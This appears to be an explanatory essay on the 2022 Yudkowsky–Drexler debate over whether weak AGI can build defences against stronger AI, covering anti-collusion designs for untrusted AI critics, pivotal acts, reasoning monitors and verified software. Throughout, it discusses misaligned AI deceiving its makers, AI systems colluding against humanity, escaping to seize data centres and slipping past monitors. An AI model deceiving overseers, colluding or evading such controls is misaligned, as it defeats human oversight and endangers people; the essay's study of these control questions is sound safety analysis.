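# Weak and strong AGI: whether the distinction holds, and what weaker AI systems could do against stronger ones

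## The question and the 2022 exchange behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, unlike a chess engine, which does only one. Weak and strong AGI refer to lower and higher ranges of general cognitive power. A strong AGI could outplan the people and institutions trying to contain it, while a weak AGI has the same breadth without great power. If weak systems come first, there will be a period of unknown length when people have weak AGI but nobody has strong AGI yet. People who expect strong systems to be dangerous disagree about whether anything that could be done in that period would help enough.

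In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger from AI, commented on a post by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his books on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky granted that developers might manage to keep relatively weak AGI systems from cooperating with one another, but asked what anyone planned to do with such systems that would "flip the tables strongly enough" to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler called this the key question and thought the answer was clear, at least in outline. People could use the weaker systems to build defences before the stronger ones arrived. He described this as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor" rather than flipping it, and wrote that strong systems could then plan whatever they wanted, with limited effect.

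### What Drexler had proposed

The post, "Applying superintelligence without collusion", appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 8 November 2022 (LessWrong, 2022). Drexler adapted it from *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in January 2019, according to his author page. The post was about how to get useful work out of very capable AI systems that nobody has reason to trust.

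The reason for distrust is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen by accident. Training rewards behaviour that looks right on the training examples, so a system may learn aims that fit those examples but differ from what its developers want in other situations. A capable misaligned system could behave well when observed and give deceptive answers when deception serves its aims.

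An obvious remedy is to have other AI systems check the answers. Drexler challenged the standard objection that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. He thought researchers had avoided a whole class of designs because of this belief, without ever making the case for it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had looked into the case for inevitable collusion in 2015, but in 2022 Drexler said he had still seen no explicit argument for it.

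Collusion, on Drexler's account, is hard when the actors are many and different, when information passes only through narrow channels, when each decision stands alone rather than being one of many rounds, and when a single defector can ruin the plan. The opposite conditions make it easy. Engineers can create the conditions that make it hard, and Drexler argued that they would often want to anyway, because the same choices improve the quality of the answers.

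In practice, an operator would follow roughly this procedure. The operator gives a problem to several systems with different training, and each proposes a solution. Other systems, rewarded in training for finding faults, criticise the proposals. The operator limits which components can exchange messages and keeps each model fixed between problems, so that no model can remember earlier dealings or repay a favour. Many components also have little information about the larger situation. A deceptive proposal gets through only if every critic able to spot it stays silent without having arranged to do so.

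Suppose that each of ten critics has a 30 percent chance of exposing a given deception, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail to expose it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. If the ten critics are copies that reason identically, the chance stays at 70 percent, however many are added. The benefit of adding critics therefore depends on how independent their decisions are, which is why Drexler put so much weight on diversity.

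Drexler argued only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, against people who held that none could, so an arrangement that fails does not refute him. One commenter found this standard unhelpful, because researchers have to choose between approaches by how likely each is to work. The same commenter expected copies of one model to have no reason to betray each other, doubted that anyone could isolate models deployed over the internet, and noted that large language models learn from much the same text. Drexler agreed that copies need care and that for some purposes a designer must count them as a single source. Even with copies, he said, a designer can withhold a shared clock, which makes coordinated timing difficult, and can rerun a system from a saved state under different conditions to see whether its behaviour changes. Many of the roles he had in mind call for different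 systems anyway.

Drexler did not intend the proposal to make the world safe by itself. In January 2025 he republished the argument in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, under the title *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, and wrote that guaranteed good behaviour from a superintelligent system would not be sufficient for safety. Incompetent or malicious people could still build a dangerous system of their own, so defences would have to last for safety to last. Preventing collusion gives people answers they can rely on, but it doesn't settle what they should ask for. The 2022 post discussed that only briefly, at the end, where Drexler suggested contests between AI attackers and AI defenders on questions of global strategic stability.

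### How the thread reached its question

Yudkowsky's first reply addressed collusion. He imagined twenty entities much smarter than their makers, all of whom would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, and saw a certain hubris in expecting to make them betray one another. Such systems could model one another's reasoning and cooperate on condition that the others did the same. People cannot model the systems that well, so they cannot join the bargain. In terms of the calculation above, he denied that the critics' decisions would be independent, however different their training.

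Participants also disagreed about whether AI systems with different aims would be rivals or allies. One thought they would be rivals, since each would want the same resources, and that they might ally with people as readily as with each other. Another replied that such rivals could still cooperate against humanity. Two systems could both prefer getting rid of humanity and tossing a coin for the universe to letting people switch them both off, because half a chance at everything is better than no chance. Only systems with exactly opposed aims would have no such bargain to make. Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with exactly opposed aims might turn on each other, but said that making them would take far more control over an AI's aims than current training methods offer.

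Drexler was unmoved and wrote that dismissing a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky replied that there would be no formal proof, since the space of possible minds is wide and surely contains some set of twenty superintelligences in which one defects. He cared about which of those minds developers could actually reach with current methods before the world ends. He could believe that they might get some relatively weak systems into a state of noncooperation, but he conceded nothing about strong ones. From then on, the two argued about what weak systems are good for.

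The idea of passive safety helps explain the concession. An AI system is passively safe when it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its aims. This is attractive because it does not require anyone to have read or shaped those aims correctly. But the same lack of ability may leave the system of little use against a stronger one.

"Flipping the tables" refers to what Yudkowsky and others call a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022), a digest that covered Drexler's post the week it appeared, uses the term for acts that would end the period of risk. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that disassembles all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train large models, though he said in the thread that he had a simpler task in mind that he preferred not to name. In effect, he challenged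 Drexler to give an example of a weak pivotal act, one that a passively safe AI could carry out but that people could not carry out without it.

He demanded something so drastic because he saw no stable alternative. Yudkowsky had already denied in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, that everyone could retreat to solving "safe weak problems". He argued that actors with less and less computing power become able to build a world-destroying AGI over time, and that restraint by the leading actors only delays this. Elsewhere he has put the gap between the first AGI and a fatal one at three months or two years, so the six months in his comment look more like a way of saying "soon" than a forecast.

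Drexler's answer is to try to limit what strong systems can accomplish while leaving other people free to build them. Whether that can work depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to prevent it. Encryption favours the defender, since a slightly longer key takes almost no extra computation to use but multiplies the work of anyone trying every key in turn. With unpatched software, the attacker has the advantage, because they may need only one flaw while the defender has to find and fix them all. Drexler is betting that defenders who move first, and with far more resources, can shift the balance enough to hold off a planner cleverer than they are.

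Yudkowsky objected that systems built to catch one another's deceptions must think about minds, adversaries and deception, the subjects he least wanted an AI to be good at. He thought it would be safer, though still probably fatal, to build a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology (engineering with individual molecules) and one application of it, with an alarm that ends the whole project if the AI starts to reason about minds. Several readers then asked how he could be so sure about nanotechnology. One complained that published data from scattered laboratories cannot settle how matter behaves at that scale, so even a superintelligence would need intermediate steps and physical labour that Yudkowsky skips.

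Another reader raised a doubt that neither man had addressed in these remarks, accepting that focused systems of Drexler's kind could do enough but not believing that anyone would find them in time. The reader expected less careful researchers to build a general, integrated system first unless the focused approach received something like a hundred times the resources going into general systems. That figure is a guess with no calculation behind it, but the objection does not depend on it, since a weak system capable of saving the situation is of no use if it arrives late.

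### Two other meanings of "weak" and "strong"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally understand things and have mental states. He used "weak AI" for the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Neither claim is about how much a system can do. A program with no understanding in Searle's sense could still break into a power grid, and Yudkowsky would call it strong or weak based only on its abilities.

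Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a long-running question on when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a list of tests: a version of the Turing test, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college-entrance exam) and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. These tests give forecasters a definite way to settle the question, but they do not measure whether a system could get past the people guarding it or help defend a country's computer networks. A system that passes them all might therefore fall anywhere on the scale that Yudkowsky had in mind.

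### What is in dispute

The exchange raises two questions. The first is whether AI systems really line up from weak to strong, so that the stronger one wins at whatever matters. Drexler kept the words in quotation marks and wrote of what "you call" weak systems, because he regards intelligence as a property of how well a system does particular tasks. The second question is whether anything a weaker system can do is enough to keep a stronger one from causing a catastrophe.

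The answers affect each other. If abilities increase together, a system that can design a decisive defence can probably also deceive its makers, and a system too limited to deceive them will be too limited to help. If abilities can develop separately, developers might build a system that is superb at finding software flaws but poor at manipulating people, which would make the trade-off between safety and usefulness less severe. Some trade-off may remain, because skill at finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

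Yudkowsky argues that no system weak enough to be safe is powerful enough to do the job, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *On AGI Ruin* as "Weak systems won't get it done." Drexler thinks people can use focused systems early to build defences that work even against more capable planners. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, among others, doubts that safety requires a single decisive act, and thinks many institutions, each doing a part, can reduce the risk step by step.

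## The view that no weak system can do enough

Yudkowsky set out his case against weak systems in June 2022, five months before his exchange with Drexler. It takes up points 4 to 9 and point 11 of *AGI Ruin*, a list that he himself called poorly organised. Put in order, the seven points amount to this argument:

1. Within months or a few years of the first AGI that could destroy the world, several other actors will be able to build one, and unless something stops them all, one of them will destroy the world with it.
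2. Owning a harmless AI does not stop them.
3. People cannot stop them without the help of AI.
4. An AI that could stop them would need great power, because it would have to do something that no group of people can do.
5. An AI with that much power could also do great harm, so its weakness cannot be what keeps it safe.
6. Therefore no weak pivotal act exists, and anyone who uses AI to prevent the catastrophe has to run a system that could cause one.

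The first premise depends on how quickly know-how spreads. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so Yudkowsky expected five more actors to reach the dangerous level within two years of the first. He had been no more hopeful in September 2021, when he debated the subject online with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thought the problem might turn out easier. In that debate he gave a gap of three months to two years between the first AGI and a fatal one, as a best case that assumed many other social difficulties were already resolved. In *AGI Ruin* he allowed one exception, a severe worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and software.

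He discussed the second premise only briefly. A sponge does nothing dangerous, he wrote, but a laboratory that builds one has done nothing about the less careful laboratory six months behind it.

The fifth premise has more support. Yudkowsky's example is a system that drives red cars. Training that produces a good driver of red cars also produces a good driver of blue ones, because the two tasks are almost the same. A developer might get the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but cannot prevent it from having the ability. He told Ngo that GPT-3, an early large language model, was evidence for his view. The economist Robin Hanson had expected developers to need separate training for many separate subjects, and GPT-3 generalised even more widely than Yudkowsky had argued it would. Ngo drew a different lesson from GPT-3, which could do a fair amount of reasoning while hardly pursuing any goals.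 The car example also makes the premise look easier to defend than it is, because a car's colour has no bearing on how to drive it, whereas finding software flaws and manipulating people differ in ways that might matter.

Point 11 deals with an AI that can do only what it has practised. Such a system might well be safe, since its developers could train it on harmless exercises and it would be useless at anything else. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can practise a pivotal act. Training usually takes a vast number of attempts, and a developer could not fail a thousand times at disabling the world's GPUs without people noticing. The system therefore has to succeed in situations unlike any it was trained on, and that ability makes an AI dangerous. In point 9 he compared a system with that ability to the core of a nuclear reactor, which is safe only while its operators maintain the conditions that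 prevent a meltdown.

In August 2022, eight safety researchers on the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated each point of *AGI Ruin*. They largely agreed that abilities spread beyond the tasks developers want. They split over whether the world could decide against building AGI, whether limited AI is insufficient, and whether weak pivotal acts exist. They disagreed most with the claim that a pivotal act is necessary. Several agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts only if, for example, the act must be a single drastic move or must prevent every other AGI from ever existing. One who rejected the claim thought there might be engineering solutions that need little general-purpose agency.

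Eight people are a small sample, and they spoke for themselves rather than for DeepMind. They said their ratings mixed up whether a statement is true with whether it makes disaster likely. Still, they objected mostly to how much Yudkowsky thinks somebody has to do, and much less to his view that powerful systems are also dangerous.

### "Burn all GPUs" as a measure of power

Yudkowsky has said repeatedly that the GPU example is not a plan. In the 2021 version, an AI designs self-replicating machines of molecular size that spread through the open air and melt only GPUs. He considers this a poor choice of task because the machines would have to cope with a very complicated environment and developers would have to get many details right. He doesn't name the simpler act because every strong enough act that he knows of is one people can't discuss in politics.

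Yudkowsky uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, though he calls it a mild overestimate of the power that somebody would need. When a researcher proposes a method, he asks how they would use it to align a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. He says many proposals fail immediately, either because the system could not do anything so large or because a system that could do it would be hard to align.

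This is useful for exposing proposals that offer nothing beyond harmlessness. It does less to show that weak systems fall short, because an overestimate sets an upper limit on the power required and the argument needs a lower limit. The argument therefore depends on how "mild" the overestimate is, which outsiders cannot check as long as the smaller act has no name. Weak systems cannot meet the real requirement if it lies just below burning GPUs, but some might if it lies far below.

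### Why people have not done it already

Yudkowsky has another argument that does not depend on the measure. If saving the world did not take superintelligence, he told Ngo, "we could go do that thing right now", and as far as he could tell nobody can. A determined group of people should be able to do anything a weak AI could do to save the world, so they would have no reason to wait for the AI. If the task is beyond any such group, it needs a system that can work out things they could not, and he doesn't expect that system to be weak.

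He adds that unaided people fail partly because the actors they would have to stop do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. One reader of *AGI Ruin* took this further and argued that a laboratory whose AI can defeat every other laboratory's plans should expect the AI to be able to defeat the laboratory's own plans too, including by taking control of the data centre it runs in.

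That is a good point about acts of force, but other laboratories might welcome some pivotal acts. The forum post *Is this a weak pivotal act* was written by someone who had often seen the claim that no weak pivotal acts exist but could not find an explanation for it. It proposes tiny machines that destroy only evil AGIs, and suggests that developers elsewhere might be glad of them because they could then stop worrying about safety. It asks whether the act fails to count as weak because it is too active or because it is illegal. Neither matters under the definition, in which "weak" describes the AI rather than the act. An AI able to design machines that hunt down a hostile AGI anywhere on Earth could also design machines that do many other things, so it would not be passively safe.

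Yudkowsky also relies on the fact that nobody has found a weak pivotal act, though he says people have looked. Another reader replied that it is hard to prove a negative. The failed search is some evidence that no such act exists, but in 2022 the searchers had to guess what a weak AGI would be good at, and the rules of the search excluded anything slow or shared among many institutions.

The more serious problem is a gap between the third and fifth premises. If an AI can do a task that people cannot, it surpasses people at that task, but it doesn't follow that it surpasses them at anything else. A pocket calculator surpasses everyone at long division. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the danger of extinction from AI by Yudkowsky's own Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted that weak AIs would have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. To conclude that an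 AI with superhuman skill at one task is generally dangerous, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that skill at that particular task spreads to other abilities.

In 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that a weak system might be enough in one imagined case. Ngo had asked whether developers could build an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Developers might then save the world with a shallow system that had memorised huge numbers of proof patterns and searched through them very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. He said that if a real pivotal act needed only theorems, finding a way to build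 such a system would immediately become the most important research there is. His objection was that no real way of saving the world looks like this. The dispute is therefore partly about which useful tasks resemble the proof, and general reasoning about weak and strong minds cannot settle that.

### What quantity and speed add

An AI can also outdo people without any superhuman skill, because many copies of it can run at once, around the clock. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor.

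If 30,000 agents ran all year, they would each work 8,760 hours, or 262.8 million hours in total. A person with a full-time job works roughly 2,000 hours a year. If an hour of an agent's work equalled an hour of a person's, the agents would do about 131,000 working years, which would take a company with 10,000 employees about thirteen years. Even in the six months that Yudkowsky mentioned to Drexler, they would do about 66,000.

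The argument depends mostly on that "if". Anthropic's count of running agents doesn't measure how much useful work they finished. The agents also take up people's time. Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, and Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude works fully autonomously in none of the areas that Anthropic measured.

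Figures from OpenAI, a rival company, suggest how far hours and results can differ. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation by mid-August. OpenAI does not claim that the organisation was therefore getting about four times the work it got from people alone, which would require an agent-workday to be worth as much as a human one. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such measures. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

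No single rate converts agent hours into human hours. On routine programming, an agent may do in minutes what takes a person a day, but on a problem the model cannot solve, even 131,000 years of attempts are worth nothing. Adding agents helps least where they share a weakness, as copies of one model probably do, because they will all overlook the same things.

The human part of the work sets another limit. As the rest of a job gets faster, the part that nobody can speed up increasingly determines how long the whole job takes, an effect computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does nine tenths of a project a hundred times faster and people do the last tenth at their old speed, the whole project goes only about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it at most ten times faster. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

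Quantity therefore helps most when people can divide a task into many separate parts and easily recognise a good result. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put this at 16 hours or more for the model Claude Mythos Preview. At a 50 percent success rate, five independent attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success, but this is of little use unless a test can pick out an attempt that worked. Such tests exist for mathematical proofs, which a program can check, and for the search for software flaws, where a working attack proves that the flaw exists. Attempts to reproduce a published result from its code and data can also be checked, and on a benchmark of such tasks AI systems went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to nearly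 the maximum score fifteen months later.

Other tasks cannot be sped up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeats some of Anthropic's examples: more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, move an election ahead of its constitutional date, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. Negotiations between rival governments probably belong in this group too, as does any drastic act that allows only one attempt, because numbers help largely by making it possible to fail and try again.

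This weakens the claim that people could already do whatever a weak AI could do. People know how to examine every widely used program for flaws but have never had the staff to do it. A hundred thousand extra years of work could be enough, even if no agent were cleverer than a competent engineer. But checking software thoroughly would not stop anyone from training an AGI, and other laboratories will have large numbers of agents too. Yudkowsky could accept that having many agents makes weak systems far more useful and still hold that nothing they can do is pivotal in his sense.

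### One AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

If somebody has to run a dangerous system, Yudkowsky wants it to be dangerous in as few ways as possible. Ngo suggested using the AI to make faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require the AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than molecular engineering.

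The nanotechnology-only AI that he described to Drexler reflects the same preference. Its developers would try to make it accept correction, and would train it without ready-made knowledge of AI design, its programmers or other minds. An alarm would go off if the AI reasoned about those subjects anyway, but it would rely on a monitor that covers only part of the AI's internal processing.

Yudkowsky also argued that the alarm has to end the whole project, because if the developers only interrupted the forbidden train of thought and carried on, they would die when the twentieth such thought got past the monitor. Even a monitor with a 90 percent chance of catching each thought, independently of the others, has only a 12 percent chance of catching all twenty.

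An AI confined to one subject is consistent with what he says about red and blue cars, because he doesn't assume this AI would lack the ability to think about minds. He describes a strong system under restraint, and the design includes an alarm because he expects the system to have that ability or be close to having it.

Yudkowsky told readers who doubted the technology that living cells already contain working molecular machinery. Proteins keep their folded shapes through weak forces, and he thinks physics and existing design studies show that machines with much stronger chemical bonds would be to bacteria what aeroplanes are to birds. In a separate discussion, a critic, quoting from memory, said that by Drexler's own calculations such a device might need 10^15 atoms with very few errors, while laboratory work had been stuck since the 1990s at error rates above 80 percent per atom. At 80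 percent, the chance of placing ten atoms correctly in a row is about one in ten million. The critic claimed only that the technology would not arrive in the period that matters.

One reader could easily believe in a blind replicator, which would resemble a bacterium, but found one that seeks out computer chips much less believable. The same reader asked how anyone knows that a useful pivotal technology can be designed without thinking about minds. If it can't, the alarm for such thinking would go off during normal work.

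The complaint in the thread about scattered laboratory data is essentially about how many experiments the work would need. Elsewhere, a commenter estimated how far thinking alone could go by imagining a team of people who can think for a billion years, with a fixed budget of 10^30 computer operations for simulations and effectively no interesting experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40 percent chance of succeeding, then called the question mostly unimportant, since much weaker AIs would have made people obsolete before any system that powerful existed. The figure is a guess, but such a low chance after a billion years of thought suggests that the work depends heavily on experiments. Experiments take time, equipment and suppliers, and other people can see them.

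If the sceptics are right, Yudkowsky's preferred way out would not work, and weak systems would gain nothing directly from that. But a hostile AI would lose the same shortcut and have to work through ordinary factories, networks and institutions, which would give people more time to react. His argument could still hold, because an AI might do great harm by other means, but there would be a longer period in which something less than a pivotal act could help.

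### From a pivotal act to a halt

MIRI now wants governments to halt AI development. *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome unless they do, and MIRI's research leadership puts the probability above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response soon. MIRI also says a sufficiently aggressive response can avert the catastrophe. If extinction is the default without a halt, the halt has to be international, because other countries could continue the work if one stopped alone.

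This follows from the 2022 argument. Yudkowsky had already said that only a worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would remove the time limit rather than postpone it. If weak systems cannot do enough and nobody knows how to make strong ones safe, people themselves have to stop everyone from building strong ones. He and MIRI have changed what they ask for, but they still hold that weak AI will not do enough.

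The call for a halt casts doubt on the third premise, that people cannot stop the other actors without AI, because an enforced agreement between governments would stop them without it. MIRI can reply that people could do this in principle but will probably fail to do it in time. The premise then becomes a political forecast, and weak systems might improve the odds of success. One of the DeepMind researchers thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky made fun of a similar idea, that GPT-4 could improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He was surely right that this alone would stop no laboratory, but an AI that helped inspectors find undeclared data centres would have a government's backing.

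The value of such help depends on the obstacles to an agreement. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* argued that one would be hard to reach because AI's benefits are large, the many competitors include governments, and nobody knows exactly at what point AI becomes dangerous. In the commenter's view, cheating would also be very rewarding and hard for inspectors to detect. A ban on making GPUs might be easier to verify, the commenter added, but would create many more opponents. Weak AI could plausibly help detect cheating, but it has less to offer where a government does not want an agreement. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged slower development, which is still far less than a halt. Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

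## The view that weaker systems can build defences first

In a brief 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Drexler wrote that systems Yudkowsky would call weak can still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and attack exercises, as long as each task is limited in time and resources. He argued that people should use these systems to build what he called a defensively stable world, one whose defences hold even against planners more capable than the defenders. He has since filled in much of the plan, mostly in his newsletter.

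An electricity grid is a useful example. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann cited estimates of up to $1 trillion in damage from a cyber attack on the American grid, and expected repairs to take months or even years. On Drexler's plan, people would ask several competing AI systems to design a tougher control network, each with a deadline and a computing budget. Other systems would attack the designs in simulation and report every way in they found. After several rounds of revision, people would choose a design, with advice from other systems assigned to point out problems. Specialised systems would then each carry out part of the work, with their own authority and budget, and others would monitor the result. The attack exercises would continue after the new network was running.

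Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of two years of the newsletter, compares this to how institutions put spacecraft on the Moon although no single person understood the whole project. Drexler thinks the limits matter because a system that has to finish an assignment on time and within budget does the job better by using fewer resources, so it has no reason to gather more.

According to the same summary, safety tools can be as capable as the systems they secure, so Drexler's plan depends less on using weak systems than the 2022 exchange suggests. But if the defenders' systems are very capable, passive safety no longer protects anyone from them, and the plan relies on the task limits and the arrangements against collusion. Drexler does not expect everyone to work this way, and he has written elsewhere that planners must allow for dangerous agents, whether these act on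 their own or under human direction.

### Three advantages for defenders

Drexler claimed three advantages for defenders who start early, and each could fail without the others.

Defenders can start work before capable adversaries exist. They can fix vulnerabilities that nobody can yet exploit and decide which systems to rebuild first. The value of this head start depends on how long it lasts. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler suggested that once AI had sped up design and production, countries could change their military postures within years, and conceivably within months. He wants analysts to prepare plans now that leaders need not endorse until events force them to act.

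But defenders may have the chance to act first and not take it. Peterson and colleagues point out that computer scientists have known most of the techniques for building secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. A multi-trillion-dollar industry grew up on insecure foundations anyway, and replacing them would mean rebuilding nearly everything. Small companies have little reason to try, since attackers prefer bigger targets. By the time a company is big enough to attract attacks, it can afford to manage its weaknesses without fixing them. Peterson and colleagues doubt that even a major breach would change this. Frightened organisations would probably put more effort into familiar methods, because unfamiliar ones look too risky in an emergency.

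Drexler also expects defenders to have far more resources than attackers. He considers the usual talk of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy on a similar scale. Suppose that stopping an attack takes ten times the resources needed to mount it. Defenders with a hundred times the attacker's resources can still stop it easily. But if they must protect a thousand separate targets and the attacker needs to hit only one, they need ten thousand times the attacker's resources. Greater resources therefore help most where one piece of work protects many targets, as with software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

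The defenders' remaining advantage is that they can restrict the resources later adversaries obtain. An AI that has escaped its developers owns no factories or data centres and must buy, borrow or steal what it needs. Secure computers make stealing harder, so ordinary defence already provides some of this restriction. The rest requires denying resources to people who want them, which makes the plan look less purely defensive.

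### Why a better planner might achieve little

A plan needs physical means, such as machines, materials, money and helpers, and openings, such as an unlocked door or a flaw in a program. Better planning helps an attacker find the best available route, but it does not create new routes.

How much greater intelligence helps therefore depends on the game. A superintelligence would beat a child at chess every time, but it could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play always secures at least a draw. Drexler hopes that defenders can make greater intelligence less of an advantage, at least where losing would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky can reply that nobody knows all the rules of the real world, so a stronger planner may find moves that the defenders did not know were possible.

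*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) includes the thesis that humanity can survive a superintelligence with the wrong aims, though the essay deliberately omits hedges and caveats. According to a commenter on the LessWrong copy, people who believe the opposite expect an escaped superintelligence to defeat humanity easily by building tiny self-replicating factories that grow as fast as bacteria, and think that the best possible AI research would probably need very little computing power.

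If those people are right, limiting an adversary's resources achieves almost nothing, because the adversary needs only a tiny amount to start. The doubts about nanotechnology in the 2022 thread are relevant because a planner that needs years of experiments gives defenders many chances to intervene.

### What a proof about software guarantees

In software, people can say precisely which actions are impossible. If a program accepts a 64-bit number, a computer testing a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A mathematical proof instead covers every value at once by reasoning from the program's text. Another program, the proof checker, then confirms each step, and it is small and simple enough for people to examine thoroughly.

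Many attacks work by sending a program more data than it has room for, so that the excess overwrites something important. If the checker accepts a proof that the program never writes past the end of the space set aside for each piece of data, no input can cause this, even one chosen by a superintelligence. Drexler's *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* (2024) lists other properties that almost everyone wants: a program should not crash, hang or let intruders tamper with its data. He thinks people would have to do very little work to specify these, because they apply to nearly every program.

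The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls what each can reach. In a correctly configured system, programs on seL4 can interact only through explicitly granted channels. If an organisation runs an older system such as Linux in one compartment, an attacker who takes over that compartment cannot reach the rest. Peterson and colleagues called seL4 the best example of a kernel that seems secure, and reported that it had withstood an attack exercise that no other software had.

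*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of code. That is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a day's work for each line of code.

The guarantee also has gaps, because a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, the formal statement of what it should do. If the specification leaves something out, a verified program can still do harm. Drexler mentions the rule that flight control software should never command an aircraft to crash. Everyone agrees with this rule, but somebody still has to express it in mathematics. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, counts writing requirements among the hardest parts of software engineering.

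Hardware is another gap. An attacker can sometimes change data in a memory chip by reading a neighbouring row very rapidly, an attack called RowHammer. A proof that assumes memory keeps what the program stored there does not cover this. seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another only if the processor doesn't reveal them through the time that operations take. Someone could also tamper with a chip during manufacture. And an attacker who deceives or bribes an authorised operator may not need any flaw in the software.

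RowHammer illustrates Yudkowsky's worry about unknown moves well. Even so, the proof leaves a clever attacker far fewer openings. Those that remain lie in its assumptions, which defenders can list, test and try to protect by other means.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that researchers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, but that few engineers in industry use the method, even for medical devices and aircraft. He expects AI to make it mainstream. According to the summary that gives the seL4 figures, AI assistants can already write proof scripts with expert guidance, and full automation may follow within years.

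Drexler gave the technical reason in 2024. Searching for a proof is like playing Go in that success is unambiguous, but the player can take back any number of moves. A bad step wastes computing time but cannot produce a false result, and every success becomes training data for better models. Zhang (2025), in *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?*, adds that nobody has to read the proof once the checker has accepted it, so it doesn't matter how untidy it is. People can therefore use a proof from an AI they do not trust.

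Yudkowsky objected to his own story of the aliens who wanted a proof, saying that no real way of saving the world looks like proving a theorem. Verified software is a partial exception, because the claim that a kernel keeps programs apart can be stated as a theorem. Proving it would make the world harder to attack, but would not prevent anyone from training an AGI.

At seL4's rate, a program of 30 million lines, the same order of size as the Linux kernel, would take about 69,000 person-years to verify. That is beyond any human workforce but close to what 30,000 agents could do in six months, which is 66,000 working years if they get as much done per hour as people. The estimate may be too low, because a large program has more parts that affect one another and may need more work per line. Engineers also can't usually prove old code secure. Drexler stresses that they develop the code and the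 proof together, so most existing software would need replacing. Project Glasswing, one of the cyber defence programmes of 2026, instead looks for flaws in software already in use, which is quicker but doesn't guarantee finding them all.

The specification also matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Drexler suggests that AI systems help people write it by explaining the options, simulating the results and pointing out unwanted consequences. A deceptive system could deliberately leave out a requirement, and the checker would then certify a program with the weakness that requirement would have ruled out. People would need several independent systems to examine the specification, so the plan would again depend on the arrangements against collusion. Verified software could help enforce those arrangements, since engineers could prove that two AI systems have no communication channel between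 them or that neither keeps information from earlier tasks.

This view is still mostly a forecast. In *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, Galois, a company that does verification work, describes verified systems as still rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another. Kleppmann and Drexler give good reasons to expect cheaper proofs, but they have not shown that the owners of old software will replace it, and secure computing failed at that step before.

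### Decentralised defence and d/acc

The 2017 paper has much in common with Drexler's thinking. It was written for the Foresight Institute, a California organisation concerned with future technologies, and Mark Miller, who co-wrote it, had written with Drexler in the 1980s. The paper takes up Drexler's 1986 idea of an active shield, a network of defensive systems that would detect attacks made with advanced nanotechnology and respond to them. Many parties would run the monitoring systems, which would also monitor one another and act against any that malfunctioned. People would see the information the systems collected only if it met criteria agreed in advance. The designs would be public, and every country would switch the shield on at the same time.

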